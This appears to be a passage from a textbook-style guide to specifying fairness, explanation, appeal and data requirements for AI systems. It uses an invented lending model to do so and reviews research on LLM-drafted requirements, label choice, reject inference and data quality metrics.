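P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

The first line compares wrongful refusals, and the second compares approvals of people who would default. The measure is based on the claim that people who would behave the same way deserve the same chance, and that the model's mistakes shouldn't fall mainly on one group. It takes repayment as given, so it doesn't account for why more people in group B default.

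Equal precision requires

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

This reflects the idea that a recommendation should mean the same thing for everyone. If approved applicants in group B default more often than those in group A, loan officers have reason to trust the model less for group B, and a larger share of that group's borrowers end up with debt they can't repay.

Suppose that, of every 10,000 applicants, a model recommends refusing 543 in group A and 172 in group B. Of those, 300 in group A and 100 in group B would have defaulted.

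| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 8,457 / 9,000 = 94.0% | 828 / 1,000 = 82.8% | 11.2 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 243 / 8,100 = 3.0% | 72 / 800 = 9.0% | 6.0 |
| Precision of approvals | 7,857 / 8,457 = 92.9% | 728 / 828 = 87.9% | 5.0 |

This model delivers the business value on the lender's page because it catches 400 defaults and refuses fewer than 10% of good borrowers in each group. It also satisfies the four-fifths rule, since the lower approval rate, 82.8%, is 88% of the higher one, 94.0%. But borrowers in group B who would repay are three times as likely to be refused as those in group A. Because the groups default at different rates, no realistic model could equalise all three measures, so the lender has to choose which to prioritise.

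### The lender's fairness requirement

The lender chooses the wrongful refusal rate. This measure covers only people who would have repaid, so it comes closest to meeting the applicants' request in the workshop, "Don't judge me by people who resemble me".

| Part | Fairness requirement |
|---|---|
| Subject | The lending model, with the cut-off the lender intends to use |
| Action | Recommend refusal for applicants who would repay about equally often in groups A and B |
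| Condition | For all complete applications, before each release and every quarter afterwards |
| Measurement | The share of repaid loans in the test data that the model would have refused, using at least 385 repaid loans from each group |
| Threshold | The two shares differ by at most 5 percentage points |
| Owner | The board's ethics leader |

The 10% ceiling and the 5-point limit on the gap between groups are both needed. The invented model's rates of 3% and 9% are under the ceiling but differ by 6 points, while a model that wrongly refused 30% of one group and 34% of the other would meet the 5-point limit despite exceeding the ceiling.

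At the five-point limit, 40 more of the 800 people in group B who would repay are refused than would be at group A's rate. The ethics leader has to be willing to defend that number to applicants. A stricter limit would be hard to test. With 385 repaid loans from each group and refusal rates near 10%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 points, so a model that treats the groups identically would often fail a two-point limit. Five points is still a compromise, because a model whose true gap is exactly five points would pass about half the time. That is a good reason to repeat the test as more loans come in.

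The requirement applies to the model, but applicants receive an officer's decision. If officers overturn refusals mainly for group A, the gap between groups could be larger in the final decisions than in the model's output. The lender therefore needs to run the same comparison on final decisions once it has some.

### Explanation, human review and appeal

Some requirements need several tests, because a single number would be too easy to satisfy. The lender could give a reason with 100% of refusals by printing "insufficient score" on every letter. The rate at which an officer overturns recommendations is also inadequate by itself, since a rate of zero could mean either that the model is excellent or that the officer doesn't read the files.

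In a paper published in August 2026, Vasconcelos and Canedo asked three commercial language models to explain decisions. The explanations failed in 22.5% to 27% of cases when they concerned a concrete decision, but in at most 1.5% when the models described their decision-making in general terms. A lender should therefore test explanations of real refusals rather than accept a general account of how the model works. The test scores whether an explanation is substantive and how readable it is, so it wouldn't catch a fluent explanation that is false.

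Their test for contesting a decision checks whether a model acknowledges a challenge, explains itself and withstands manipulation, but it counts any explicit reversal of the decision as an automatic failure. That makes some sense for a chatbot that gives in to pressure. For a lender, it would penalize the right outcome, because an appeal should succeed when the first decision was wrong.

The lender writes its three requirements as follows, with invented figures:

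| | Requirement | Tests | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | With every refusal, the officer gives the applicant the main reasons for it in plain words, and says which facts she can correct | Every refusal on file has specific reasons. In at least 90 of 100 files, improving a factor named as a reason lowers the model's risk estimate more than improving one that wasn't named. At least 16 of 20 past applicants can say what they would do next. | Head of customer service |
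| Human review | Before confirming a recommended refusal, an officer reads the file and whatever the applicant has said about her circumstances | Officers review 100 old files, 50 with recommendations known to be wrong. They reverse at least 40 of those 50 and at most 5 of the others. An observer watches a normal working day. | Board's ethics leader |
| Appeal | A refused applicant can ask for a new decision from an officer who had no part in the first and has the power to approve the loan | At least 95% of appeals get a reasoned answer within 10 working days. A debt adviser rereads 30 rejected appeals and reports any that ignore the applicant's argument. Five test applicants try to appeal using only the refusal letter. | Head of legal |

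The lender's earlier version of the review test used only the 50 wrong recommendations, so an officer who reversed every recommendation would have passed. The current version corrects this flaw.

The lender publishes the share of appeals that succeed but sets no target for it. A minimum would push officers to overturn sound decisions near the end of a quarter, and a maximum would discourage them from correcting mistakes. The debt adviser's reading is less precise than a percentage, but it is a better indication of whether anybody listened to the appeal.

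### Drafting requirements with language models

Writing all this takes time, so a team might ask a language model for a first draft. Agbese and colleagues did so with the Ethical Requirements Stack. In two workshops of about three hours each, ten researchers acted as managers, developers and other stakeholders and wrote requirements for the fitness app. ChatGPT generated requirements from the app's description, the ECCOLA cards and some of the researchers' stories.

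The exercise produced 869 requirements, 620 from ChatGPT and 249 from the researchers. ChatGPT covered every theme, produced the most requirements on privacy and data, and wrote mainly at the story level. The researchers concentrated on communication and wrote more at the level of themes and epics. They produced nothing on stakeholder analysis, which identifies whom the app would affect. ChatGPT also produced little on this, and sometimes wrongly treated the card about it as an ethical principle.

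The prompts may partly explain the difference in level, because ChatGPT's first answers were vague until the researchers told it to write actionable requirements. The totals also measure volume, and someone has to read all 620 to remove the irrelevant and invented ones. Agbese and colleagues call the workshops a demonstration, not a formal validation. The workshops used one imaginary scenario, and nobody built the app.

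*Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) came closer to a test, with a system of four agents that are copies of one language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) given different instructions. A requirements engineer agent drafts requirements from a description of the software. A quality assurance agent looks for vague or overloaded requirements, and an ethics advocate agent criticises the draft on transparency, fairness and data. The engineer agent revises the draft after each round of criticism. Each critic has at most two rounds, and then a fourth agent writes up the result.

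They tried it on a detector of fake Arabic reviews and a translator for Saudi Sign Language. For comparison, they held a 30- to 40-minute interview with one researcher who knew each system, and also gave the same model a single prompt.

| | Four agents | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Interview requirements covered, out of 21 | 14 | 14 |
| Relevant requirements that only this method added | 16 | 5 |

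The paper's conclusion reports recall of 81% for the agents and 75% for the single prompt. Those figures count every generated requirement that matched an interview requirement, even when several matched the same one. If each interview requirement is counted once, both methods found two thirds of them. The agents' advantage is in the requirements they added, such as an incident response plan and a way to opt out.

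Both methods missed an important requirement, that people who appear in the sign-language training videos must sign a consent form. Reliability was also poor. The single prompt once produced a requirement to include women wearing hijabs and niqabs in the training data, but didn't do so consistently when the researchers repeated it. They analysed only one run for each system, so another run might have scored quite differently. The interviews were with researchers, so agreement with them is weak evidence of what deaf users would have asked for.

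Where the agents lacked a figure, they sometimes left a marked placeholder, as in "statistical parity gap ≤ Z %". This practice is worth copying because a placeholder forces somebody to choose a value. People are more likely to keep a plausible number, such as the 72 hours the agents allowed for answering an appeal, without asking where it came from.

Studies of ordinary user stories had similar results. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) found that model-written stories were broadly comparable to human ones but met the criteria for acceptance less often. In *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026), models matched or slightly beat agile experts on readability but often produced repetitive or overlapping stories. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey from November, found that the evidence for requirements-gathering methods for software built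 around AI agents still came mainly from prototype demonstrations.

Models can also introduce their own priorities. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, asked models to choose the five most important of 12 values. The eight most consistent models chose the same five as a sample of AI practitioners, including fairness. A representative US sample chose performance instead of fairness. When the models then ranked requirements, including some for predicting credit card defaults, their rankings didn't consistently follow the values they had chosen. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's stated values when deciding whether to let it rank the lender's requirements.

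The best evidence on recent models concerns a narrower task, deciding what a predictive model should predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, looked at cases where past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose the lender's officers gave some risky borrowers a payment plan, and most of those borrowers then repaid. A model trained on all the records may rate such people as safe, even though they would have defaulted without the plan. One remedy is to train only on borrowers who had no plan. This works if the records include everything that influenced both who got a plan and who repaid.

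Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, and collected 9,240 responses. For the five newest, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, they found:

| Code that predicts the right quantity | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on the problem | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | 100% | 99% | 99% |

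With the same plain description, six older models succeeded only 51% to 57% of the time. Newer models are much better at using a good specification, but still can't be relied on to supply a missing one. In 57% of the child-welfare responses without guidance, the newest models mentioned the problem but wrote code that didn't solve it. The study assessed the code without running it and didn't cover lending, but its lesson applies easily there. The lender's fairness test has the same difficulty, because the lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved. Anyone who asks a model for "the wrongful refusal rate" should explain this in the prompt.

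Human review may catch fewer problems than hoped. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's preference in 86% of choices, even though the researchers had assigned the preferences at random. It is safer for people to choose the measure and the threshold before they see a draft. The model can then look for gaps over several runs, and the team can take its suggestions to applicants.

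### Three common faults

Some requirements merely restate a principle, such as "The system shall be fair." Another example is "comply with data protection law" in the Stack's privacy theme, which is harmless at the top layer but useless as an acceptance criterion. One way to spot such requirements is to substitute the name of a different product. If the sentence reads just as well for a music app as for a lending model, nobody has yet worked out what the principle means for the product being specified.

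Requirements that use verbs such as "support", "promote", "consider" and "minimise" can't be tested because no observation would contradict them. For example, an officer can "consider" an applicant's circumstances and leave no trace of it. Adjectives such as "user-friendly" cause the same problem. To check the wording of a requirement, the team can give it to two testers, who separately apply it to the same ten files. If their verdicts differ, the requirement needs to name a visible action, such as recording the applicant's explanation and the officer's answer to it.

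A missing reason for a threshold is harder to notice, because a number makes a requirement look finished. The sign is that nobody can say what would go wrong if the number were doubled. Borrowed thresholds often have this fault. Vasconcelos and Canedo adapt the 80% threshold from the four-fifths rule, which compares shares of people selected. They require a similarity of at least 0.80 between a model's answers to prompts that differ only in a trait such as gender or age. They also cite earlier work on text similarity, but the median similarity in their own test was 0.804, so nearly half the pairs fell below the threshold. The 79% failure rate they report for this test may be due as much to the threshold as to the models.

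### Does a number narrow the value?

Many people would object that fairness is more than a gap of five points, and they are right that a team with a number to meet may pursue the number instead. The invented model above has wrongful refusal rates of 3% for group A and 9% for group B, so it fails by one point. The lender could make it pass by wrongly refusing another 81 people in group A, which would raise that group's rate to 4% and leave nobody in group B better off.

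But leaving out the number wouldn't protect the value, because whoever sets the model's cut-off would then decide alone how many wrongful refusals each group gets, and applicants would have nothing to dispute. With a written threshold, a debt adviser can argue that five points is too many, or that the lender met the threshold in a way that helped no one.

The lender can keep the number subordinate to the value by writing the value next to the requirement and adding a rule that no release may close the gap by raising wrongful refusals in either group. It can also ask applicants, at validation, whether the system treats them fairly. If the system passes the test but applicants say it is unfair, the ethics leader has to reopen the requirement.

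A team should be just as careful with values that don't yield a number. Vasconcelos and Canedo could automate tests for only six of the 11 ethical risks they considered. The five they left out include misleading explanations, which depend on what a reader understands, and having no identifiable person responsible, which depends on the organisation around the model. They stress that these risks remain valid requirements and need other methods, such as expert audits and user studies. If the lender kept only the requirements its software can test, it would drop the one that somebody read an applicant's explanation before refusing her.

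## Specifying which data the system needs

To test its fairness requirement, the lender needs repaid loans from both groups, a record of each borrower's group, and a single rule for what counts as repaid. If nobody asks for these early, the team will have to test with whatever the branches happened to store.

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a team write a data requirements specification before it collects or chooses any data. The tasks below are listed in a sensible order, along with the invented lender's entries.

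| Task | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the people and conditions of use | Adults applying for a small consumer loan, in a branch or online, anywhere in the country |
| 2. Define the label | "Defaulted" if the borrower misses three payments in a row within two years, otherwise "repaid" |
| 3. List permitted sources and rights | Loan files from every branch, once the legal department has cleared them for training a model |
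| 4. State coverage for each group and condition | Groups A and B, every branch, branch and online applications, employed and self-employed people |
| 5. Set labelling rules | Written rules for payment holidays, deaths and incomplete files |
| 6. Set the volume | At least 400 repaid loans from each group for testing, and 150 defaults from group B for training |
| 7. Separate training from test data | No borrower appears in both |
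| 8. Fix retention and refresh | Keep test loans until the last test that needs them, and add newly labelled loans every quarter |

Later entries depend on earlier ones. The team can't say how many loans it needs from each group before it knows whom the model is for, and it can't write labelling rules before it has decided what the label should stand for.

### What else goes into the specification

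The template that Hutchinson and colleagues provide covers most of these tasks, though it has no field for separating training from test data. The team also uses it to state what the data are not for, whom it consulted and how it settled conflicting needs, and to make up two or three typical records. Someone at the lender who invents three loan files, for example, may notice that the form has no space for the reason a payment was late.

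In another field, the team describes what would happen if it used data that met every requirement. The lender would have to write that it would still know nothing about the people it refused.

Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish requirements, which state what data the team needs and why, from design, which states how to get them. Without this distinction, people tend to write requirements that fit a dataset they already have. Data teams also like to start collecting data before the analysis is finished. *Lifecycle-Driven Data Requirement*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, mentions this drawback too.

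Hutchinson and colleagues support the template mostly by drawing parallels with software engineering. They don't compare projects that used it with projects that didn't.

### The people and the conditions

The choice of data also determines where a model will work. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sensor that detects electric arcs in a switchboard. Its model learns what arcs look like under particular loads. If the components age, or somebody installs the same sensor in a different switchboard, nobody can guarantee that it will still detect faults.

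In the car industry, engineers specify the conditions a system is built for, called its operational design domain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) defines a very narrow one for SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

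A lender can describe its own conditions in the same way, with limits on loan size, region and how people apply. It should also state the years its records come from. If they all date from a period of low unemployment, the model is trained on few borrowers who lost a job while repaying a loan.

### Choosing the label

The best-known example of a badly chosen label comes from US healthcare. Health systems there use commercial software to pick patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and outcomes of one widely used product, which predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a proxy for need.

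Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. The model learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified.

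To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The number of chronic conditions is itself only a proxy for need, so the exact figure is debatable, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of proxy.

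Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy. A team had to compare the label with what it was supposed to represent, which can be done before training the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test of three candidate labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. That sample was enough to identify the least biased label.

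For each label, the team should write down the quantity it wants to measure, the proxy it will use, and the people for whom the two are most likely to differ. The lender uses "repaid" as a proxy for "could afford the loan", but the two differ for a borrower who kept up her payments by falling behind on rent. The lender could phone 100 borrowers who repaid and ask how they managed it. If many more in group B went without essentials, then "repaid" is a poor label for the lender's financial security requirement, even if every file is correct.

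### Sources and rights

For each source, the specification should state who collected the data, for what purpose, what permission covers the new use and when that permission ends. The same source may be acceptable for one task but not another. The lender might have permission to use ethnic origin to test for bias, under the conditions in EU law, but not as an input to the model. The lender therefore has to list rights for each field and use, because an entry such as "loan files: cleared" would not show which uses are permitted.

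A list of forbidden sources is also useful, because data scientists who need more records will look for more, and may find many in the lender's marketing department.

### Coverage and the SMIRK example

Safety engineers often sort data requirements by four properties. Data should be relevant to the conditions of use, complete across those conditions, balanced between the cases that matter, and accurate. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK under these headings.

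| Property | Number | Examples from SMIRK | A counterpart for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 7 | Every image shows a road from a vehicle's viewpoint | No mortgages or business loans |
| Complete | 7 | Pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, some partly hidden | Loans from every branch, to employed and self-employed people |
| Balanced | 3 | Enough examples to ensure fairness by gender and age | Enough repaid and defaulted loans from each group |
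| Accurate | 3 | The box drawn around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension | Every label follows the written rule |

A matrix links each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports, so an engineer who wants to drop a data requirement can see which safety requirements that would weaken. The team then generated the data in the simulator. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios (4,928 in total), and five simple shapes, such as cones, each appeared in 20 (another 100). The shapes tested whether the car would brake for things that aren't people.

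The requirements on balance are the weakest, because "ensures AI fairness" gives a tester nothing to measure. To make them concrete, the team compared its data with Swedish statistics:

| | Population | Accidents with pedestrians | Fatal accidents | SMIRK data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged under 20 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Adult men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Adult women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

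Any of the first three columns could serve as the model for a "balanced" dataset, and children would make up 12% to 27% of the examples, depending on the column. Borg and colleagues chose fatal accidents and then raised the share of women to reduce possible bias. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently, so the specification should name the reference population and explain why it was chosen.

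Requirements should also specify which part of the data they apply to. The percentages for SMIRK describe the whole dataset, but the developers kept some human figures out of the training data so that they could test the model on new ones. That left two men, one woman and no children in the training data. This did little harm, as independent testers found that the system detected 99.4% of children within 80 metres, the range its requirements covered. But the simulator had only one kind of road and perfect weather, so gaps in the training data were less likely to cause errors. The lender should set its minimum for each group separately in the training and test data.

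In the developers' tests, the model detected 99.9% of pedestrians overall but only 78% of those partly outside the picture. The data requirements included partly hidden pedestrians but did not specify how many, and the test set had only 778 such images out of 139,526, or about 0.6%. Even complete failure on these images would have barely changed the overall detection rate.

The lender's requirement to "include self-employed applicants" has the same weakness and needs a minimum number. But setting a minimum for every combination soon becomes unmanageable, since two groups, two outcomes, two ways of applying and two kinds of employment already make 16 categories. The team should set minimums for the combinations where it has some reason to expect a difference, such as self-employed people in group B, whose income may be irregular.

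### Rules for the people who label

The simulator labelled SMIRK's images automatically. Most projects depend on people to label their data, and people interpret instructions differently. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents for such projects.

The first is a negotiation card. The people who need the labels and the people who will produce them fill it in together. It has six fields: the goals of the system and model, the conditions of use and the mix of examples, ethical and legal limits, tools and categories, quality checks, and control over changes to the guidelines. In an example about emergency braking in cities, the card requires at least 10% wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children. Reviewers check a tenth of the labelled images every week, and a major change to the guidelines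 requires retraining every annotator.

The second document contains the individual rules. Each follows the pattern "when this happens, in these circumstances, the annotator shall do that", and comes with a reason, a test, a visual example and a link back to the card. A rule can cover a standard case, an edge case or an exception that the annotator should set aside. The lender's rules might include these:

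| Type | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | When a borrower misses three payments in a row within two years, in a file from any branch, label the loan "defaulted" and record the date of the third | All branches have to count in the same way |
| Edge case | When the lender has agreed to a payment holiday, don't count the paused payments as missed, but record the holiday | The borrower kept to the agreement, but might have defaulted without it |
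| Exception | When the payment history has gaps, assign no label and send the file to the data owner | A guess would look like a fact once it was in the dataset |

The reasons are worth the extra space because an employee who knows why payment holidays matter can deal sensibly with an informal arrangement that the rule doesn't mention.

To evaluate DARS, Peng and colleagues compared it with a list of 18 kinds of annotation error and their 44 root causes, taken from earlier research. They judged that the card addressed 29 of the causes and the individual rules 18, with some overlap, and that together they addressed at least one cause of every kind of error. They conclude that many errors come from poor agreement about the task rather than from careless labelling. That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence that DARS works. Its designers did the matching themselves, nobody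 measured whether annotators made fewer mistakes, and a count of causes doesn't show how often each occurs. All the errors came from the car industry, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that no document will stop annotators from getting tired.

### From the fairness requirement to a number of loans

The lender allows a gap of at most five percentage points between the two groups' wrongful refusal rates. How many loans it needs depends on how precisely it wants to measure that gap. If both rates are near p and the test data include n repaid loans from each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

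m = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

With rates near 10% and 400 repaid loans from each group, slightly more than the minimum of 385, this gives

m = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4.2 points either way. To find how many loans a narrower margin would take, the lender can rearrange the formula. For two points,

n = 2 × 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 1,730.

Halving the margin takes about four times as many loans. Only repaid loans count, and 80% of group B would repay, so the lender needs about 1,730 / 0.8 ≈ 2,160 loans from that group. Group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, so a random sample would need about 21,600 loans to include that many. If the lender samples each group separately, it needs about 2,160 loans from group B and 1,920 from group A, or 4,080 altogether.

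The narrower margin would make the test much better at catching a biased model. A model with a true gap of seven points, two more than the limit, would pass about 18% of the time with 400 repaid loans from each group and about 3% of the time with 1,730.

But the lender can't also train the model on the loans it uses for testing. Suppose it has 30,000 past loans in the usual proportions, including 3,000 from group B. Setting aside 2,160 of those for testing would leave 840 for training, with about 168 defaults, just above the minimum of 150. Setting aside 500, enough for 400 repaid loans, would leave 2,500 with about 500 defaults. The lender could partly avoid this trade-off with cross-validation, which means training several models on different parts of the data and testing each on the rest. But cross-validation shows how well the training method works in general, so the lender still needs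 untouched loans to test the model it will actually use.

The lender chooses 400 for the first release and plans to reach 1,730 as more loans finish. The ethics leader has to accept that the first test could miss a fairly serious gap.

### Keeping test data separate and up to date

If some people borrowed more than once, the lender should split its loans into training and test data by borrower rather than at random. Otherwise, the model could do well on a borrower's second loan because it had already learned from her first. Borg and colleagues had a similar problem with video, where neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they kept all the frames from one sequence on the same side when they divided the development data. The lender should also test on its most recent labelled loans, because it will use the model on future applicants.

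Engineers from another company, who had not helped build SMIRK's model, led the final tests. The lender can get some of this independence by giving the loan records for the final test to someone outside the project. Otherwise the data scientists will adjust the model after seeing the results and test again, and after enough rounds they will have fitted the model to the test data.

Hutchinson and colleagues recommend checking the dataset itself against its specification. Ideally each check ends in a pass or a fail, and if it can't, the requirement is probably unclear. Their report template also has a table for listing untested requirements and why they weren't tested. A second kind of test is meant to find harm that nobody foresaw when writing the requirements. For example, someone at the lender could try to identify a neighbour from files without names.

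Dataset maintenance needs a budget from the start. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team shouldn't create a dataset if it can't afford to maintain it and can't accept the risks of leaving it unmaintained. The lender can refresh its data only slowly because it has to wait two years before it can label a loan "repaid". Even with quarterly updates, its newest complete examples describe people who applied two years ago. An early warning label, such as one missed payment in the first six months, would be available sooner, but the lender would need to check whether it is a good proxy for the final outcome.

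### Using failures to revise the specification

No team will think of every group and condition beforehand. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, present a framework called REAL that uses a model's failures to find what the specification left out. It starts from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R.

D stands for assumptions about the world, S for the system as specified, and R for the requirements. The formula means that if the assumptions hold, a system built to the specification will meet the requirements. For software that learns, S includes the training data and the model. When the system fails, the team first checks whether the case was within the intended conditions of use. It then groups similar failures and works out which assumption or requirement may be wrong. Finally, it changes the data, the model, the rest of the system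 or the requirements, and tests again.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with an existing pedestrian detector. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to brake. They tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger model | A standard accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but processing took 28% longer and the car braked too late at short distances |
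| 50 labelled examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures continued |
| 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell to 8% |

They also changed the requirements to state how much visibility the system needs and how quickly it must respond.

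The difference between 50 and 1,000 examples shows why "add more children" would be a poor data requirement. The 8% collision rate comes from only two collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. The extra training examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the perfect score might not carry over to real streets. Bennaceur and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their framework from that of the remedies, which are standard. A competent team might have found those remedies without the framework.

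The framework's main practical benefit is that it discourages a team from treating every failure as a shortage of data. Suppose the lender's model often refuses seasonal workers who would repay. The records may contain too few of these workers, or the model may use last month's income, which assumes that people earn about the same all year. In the second case, switching to annual income would help more than adding records. The lender could also send these applications straight to an officer, or state that the model isn't for seasonal workers.

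### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

In a simulator, engineers can see what happens after every decision, but a lender only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them. Its fairness test therefore covers only people whom staff approved in the past, although the fairness requirement is meant to protect people who are refused.

The effect can be large. Suppose 800 people in group B would repay, but staff used to refuse 200 of them, so the lender has records of only the other 600. If the model would refuse 60 of those 600, the test gives a wrongful refusal rate of 10%. But the model might refuse none of the missing 200 or all of them, so the true rate could be from 60/800 = 7.5% to 260/800 = 32.5%. It is probably above 10%, because applicants whom staff considered risky will often get a high risk score from the model too.

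How much can be recovered from the records depends on why the outcomes are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes three cases. Let a denote whether the lender approved an applicant, X what the lender recorded about her, and y whether she would repay.

- If P(a | X, y) = P(a), outcomes are missing completely at random. This would require the lender to approve people by lottery.
- If P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), approval depends only on recorded facts. Some models, such as logistic regression, then need no correction in training, but the missing outcomes still distort the evaluation.
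- If approval depends on y even after accounting for X, something unrecorded influenced both the decision and repayment. An officer may have noticed in conversation that an applicant was about to lose her job.

Statistical methods called reject inference estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It concludes that the data don't identify what the correction is supposed to correct. From the records alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all 5,780 refused applicants would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but only an assumption can narrow the range. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), earlier research by Crook and Banasik found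 that the usual assumption holds only under narrow conditions.

Scoring the refused applicants with the model doesn't help either. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 refused ones. The model rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk, which the study takes as evidence that the refusals had a sound basis. But this shows only that the model and the earlier decisions agreed, which would also happen if both were wrong about the same people.

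The most reliable remedy is for the lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Using the invented model that catches 400 defaults, the lender would refuse 715 of every 10,000 applicants. If it approved one in ten of those, it would make about 72 extra loans, of which about 40 would default. At €600 lost per default and €100 earned per repaid loan, this would cost roughly €21,000. It would also leave about 40 people with a debt they couldn't repay, so the lender should keep the loans small and exclude anyone who clearly can't afford one, although it would then learn nothing about the people it excluded.

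The lender would learn little about group B from a trial of this size. Only about 17 of the extra loans would go to that group, and about seven of those borrowers would repay. The lender could tell only that the group's true wrongful refusal rate, 9% in this example, was between about 3% and 15%. To estimate the rate to within two percentage points, it would have to run the trial on nearly 100,000 applicants.

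The lender can get partial evidence more cheaply. If it assigns files to officers more or less at random, it can look at loans that lenient officers approved and strict ones would probably have refused. If it has the right to use credit bureau data, it may also be able to find out whether refused applicants repaid a loan elsewhere, though people whom every lender refused will still be missing. Until it has such evidence, the lender should state next to the measured rate that the rate covers only previously approved borrowers, and give the wider range the true rate could fall in.

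## Measuring data quality and setting thresholds

Even for the borrowers whose outcomes it knows, the lender's records may contain gaps and mistakes. A requirement for "complete and accurate data" won't help anyone find them, because it doesn't say which data it covers or how many errors are too many. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the final draft of an international standard, defines a data quality requirement as a set of properties plus acceptance criteria for a stated use. To write one, a team:

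1. states the use, such as testing the model for fairness
2. picks a characteristic, such as completeness
3. decides what to count, such as loan files without an income
4. turns the counts into a score with a formula
5. sets a threshold for the score.

The formulas are usually simple. The third and fifth steps take more thought, because they depend on what the lender will do with the data.

### Eighteen metrics

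ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) gives definitions, formulas and small examples for 18 metrics. ETSI is one of three organisations that the European Union recognises as makers of European standards. This document is only a technical report, though, and it recommends that a later specification turn the definitions into formal rules. In its announcement, ETSI sorts the metrics into four groups:

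| Group | Metrics | A question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quality | Completeness, accuracy, reliability, consistency, precision, integrity, redundancy, uniqueness | Does every file contain an income? |
| Usability | Availability, coverage, lineage, traceability, timeliness | Can staff find out where a figure came from? |
| Fairness | Label quality, measurement bias, representation bias | Do the labels follow the written rule in both groups? |
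| Privacy | Anonymity, confidentiality | Could a neighbour recognise a borrower? |

Some of the 18 metrics overlap. Redundancy and uniqueness use the same count of duplicates, while lineage and traceability both measure the share of important data items with a fully documented history. A team can therefore choose the metrics that matter for its use without calculating all of them.

### Completeness and duplication

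For completeness, let Iᵢⱼ be 1 if file i has a value in field j, and 0 if the value is missing. With N files and M required fields, the completeness of the dataset is

C = (Σᵢ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ) / (N × M).

A team can also calculate completeness for one field or one file, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose the lender has 10,000 files with 20 required fields, and the only missing values are the incomes in 300 of group B's 1,000 files. The whole dataset is 99.85% complete and the income field is 97% complete, but within group B the income field is 70% complete.

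Scattered gaps can be just as misleading. If each of the 20 fields were 99% complete and the gaps were independent, only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of files would have no gaps. A lender that dropped incomplete files would lose about 18% of its files despite a completeness score of 99%.

The duplicate rate is

D = (N − U) / N,

where U is the number of unique records. Two records count as duplicates if they match on a key, meaning one or more fields that the team has chosen. In one of ETSI's examples, the key is a national identity number, and two of five customer records count as duplicates. One of those two has the same number as another customer but a different name and email address. It probably belongs to a different person and contains a wrong number, so deleting it would remove a real customer.

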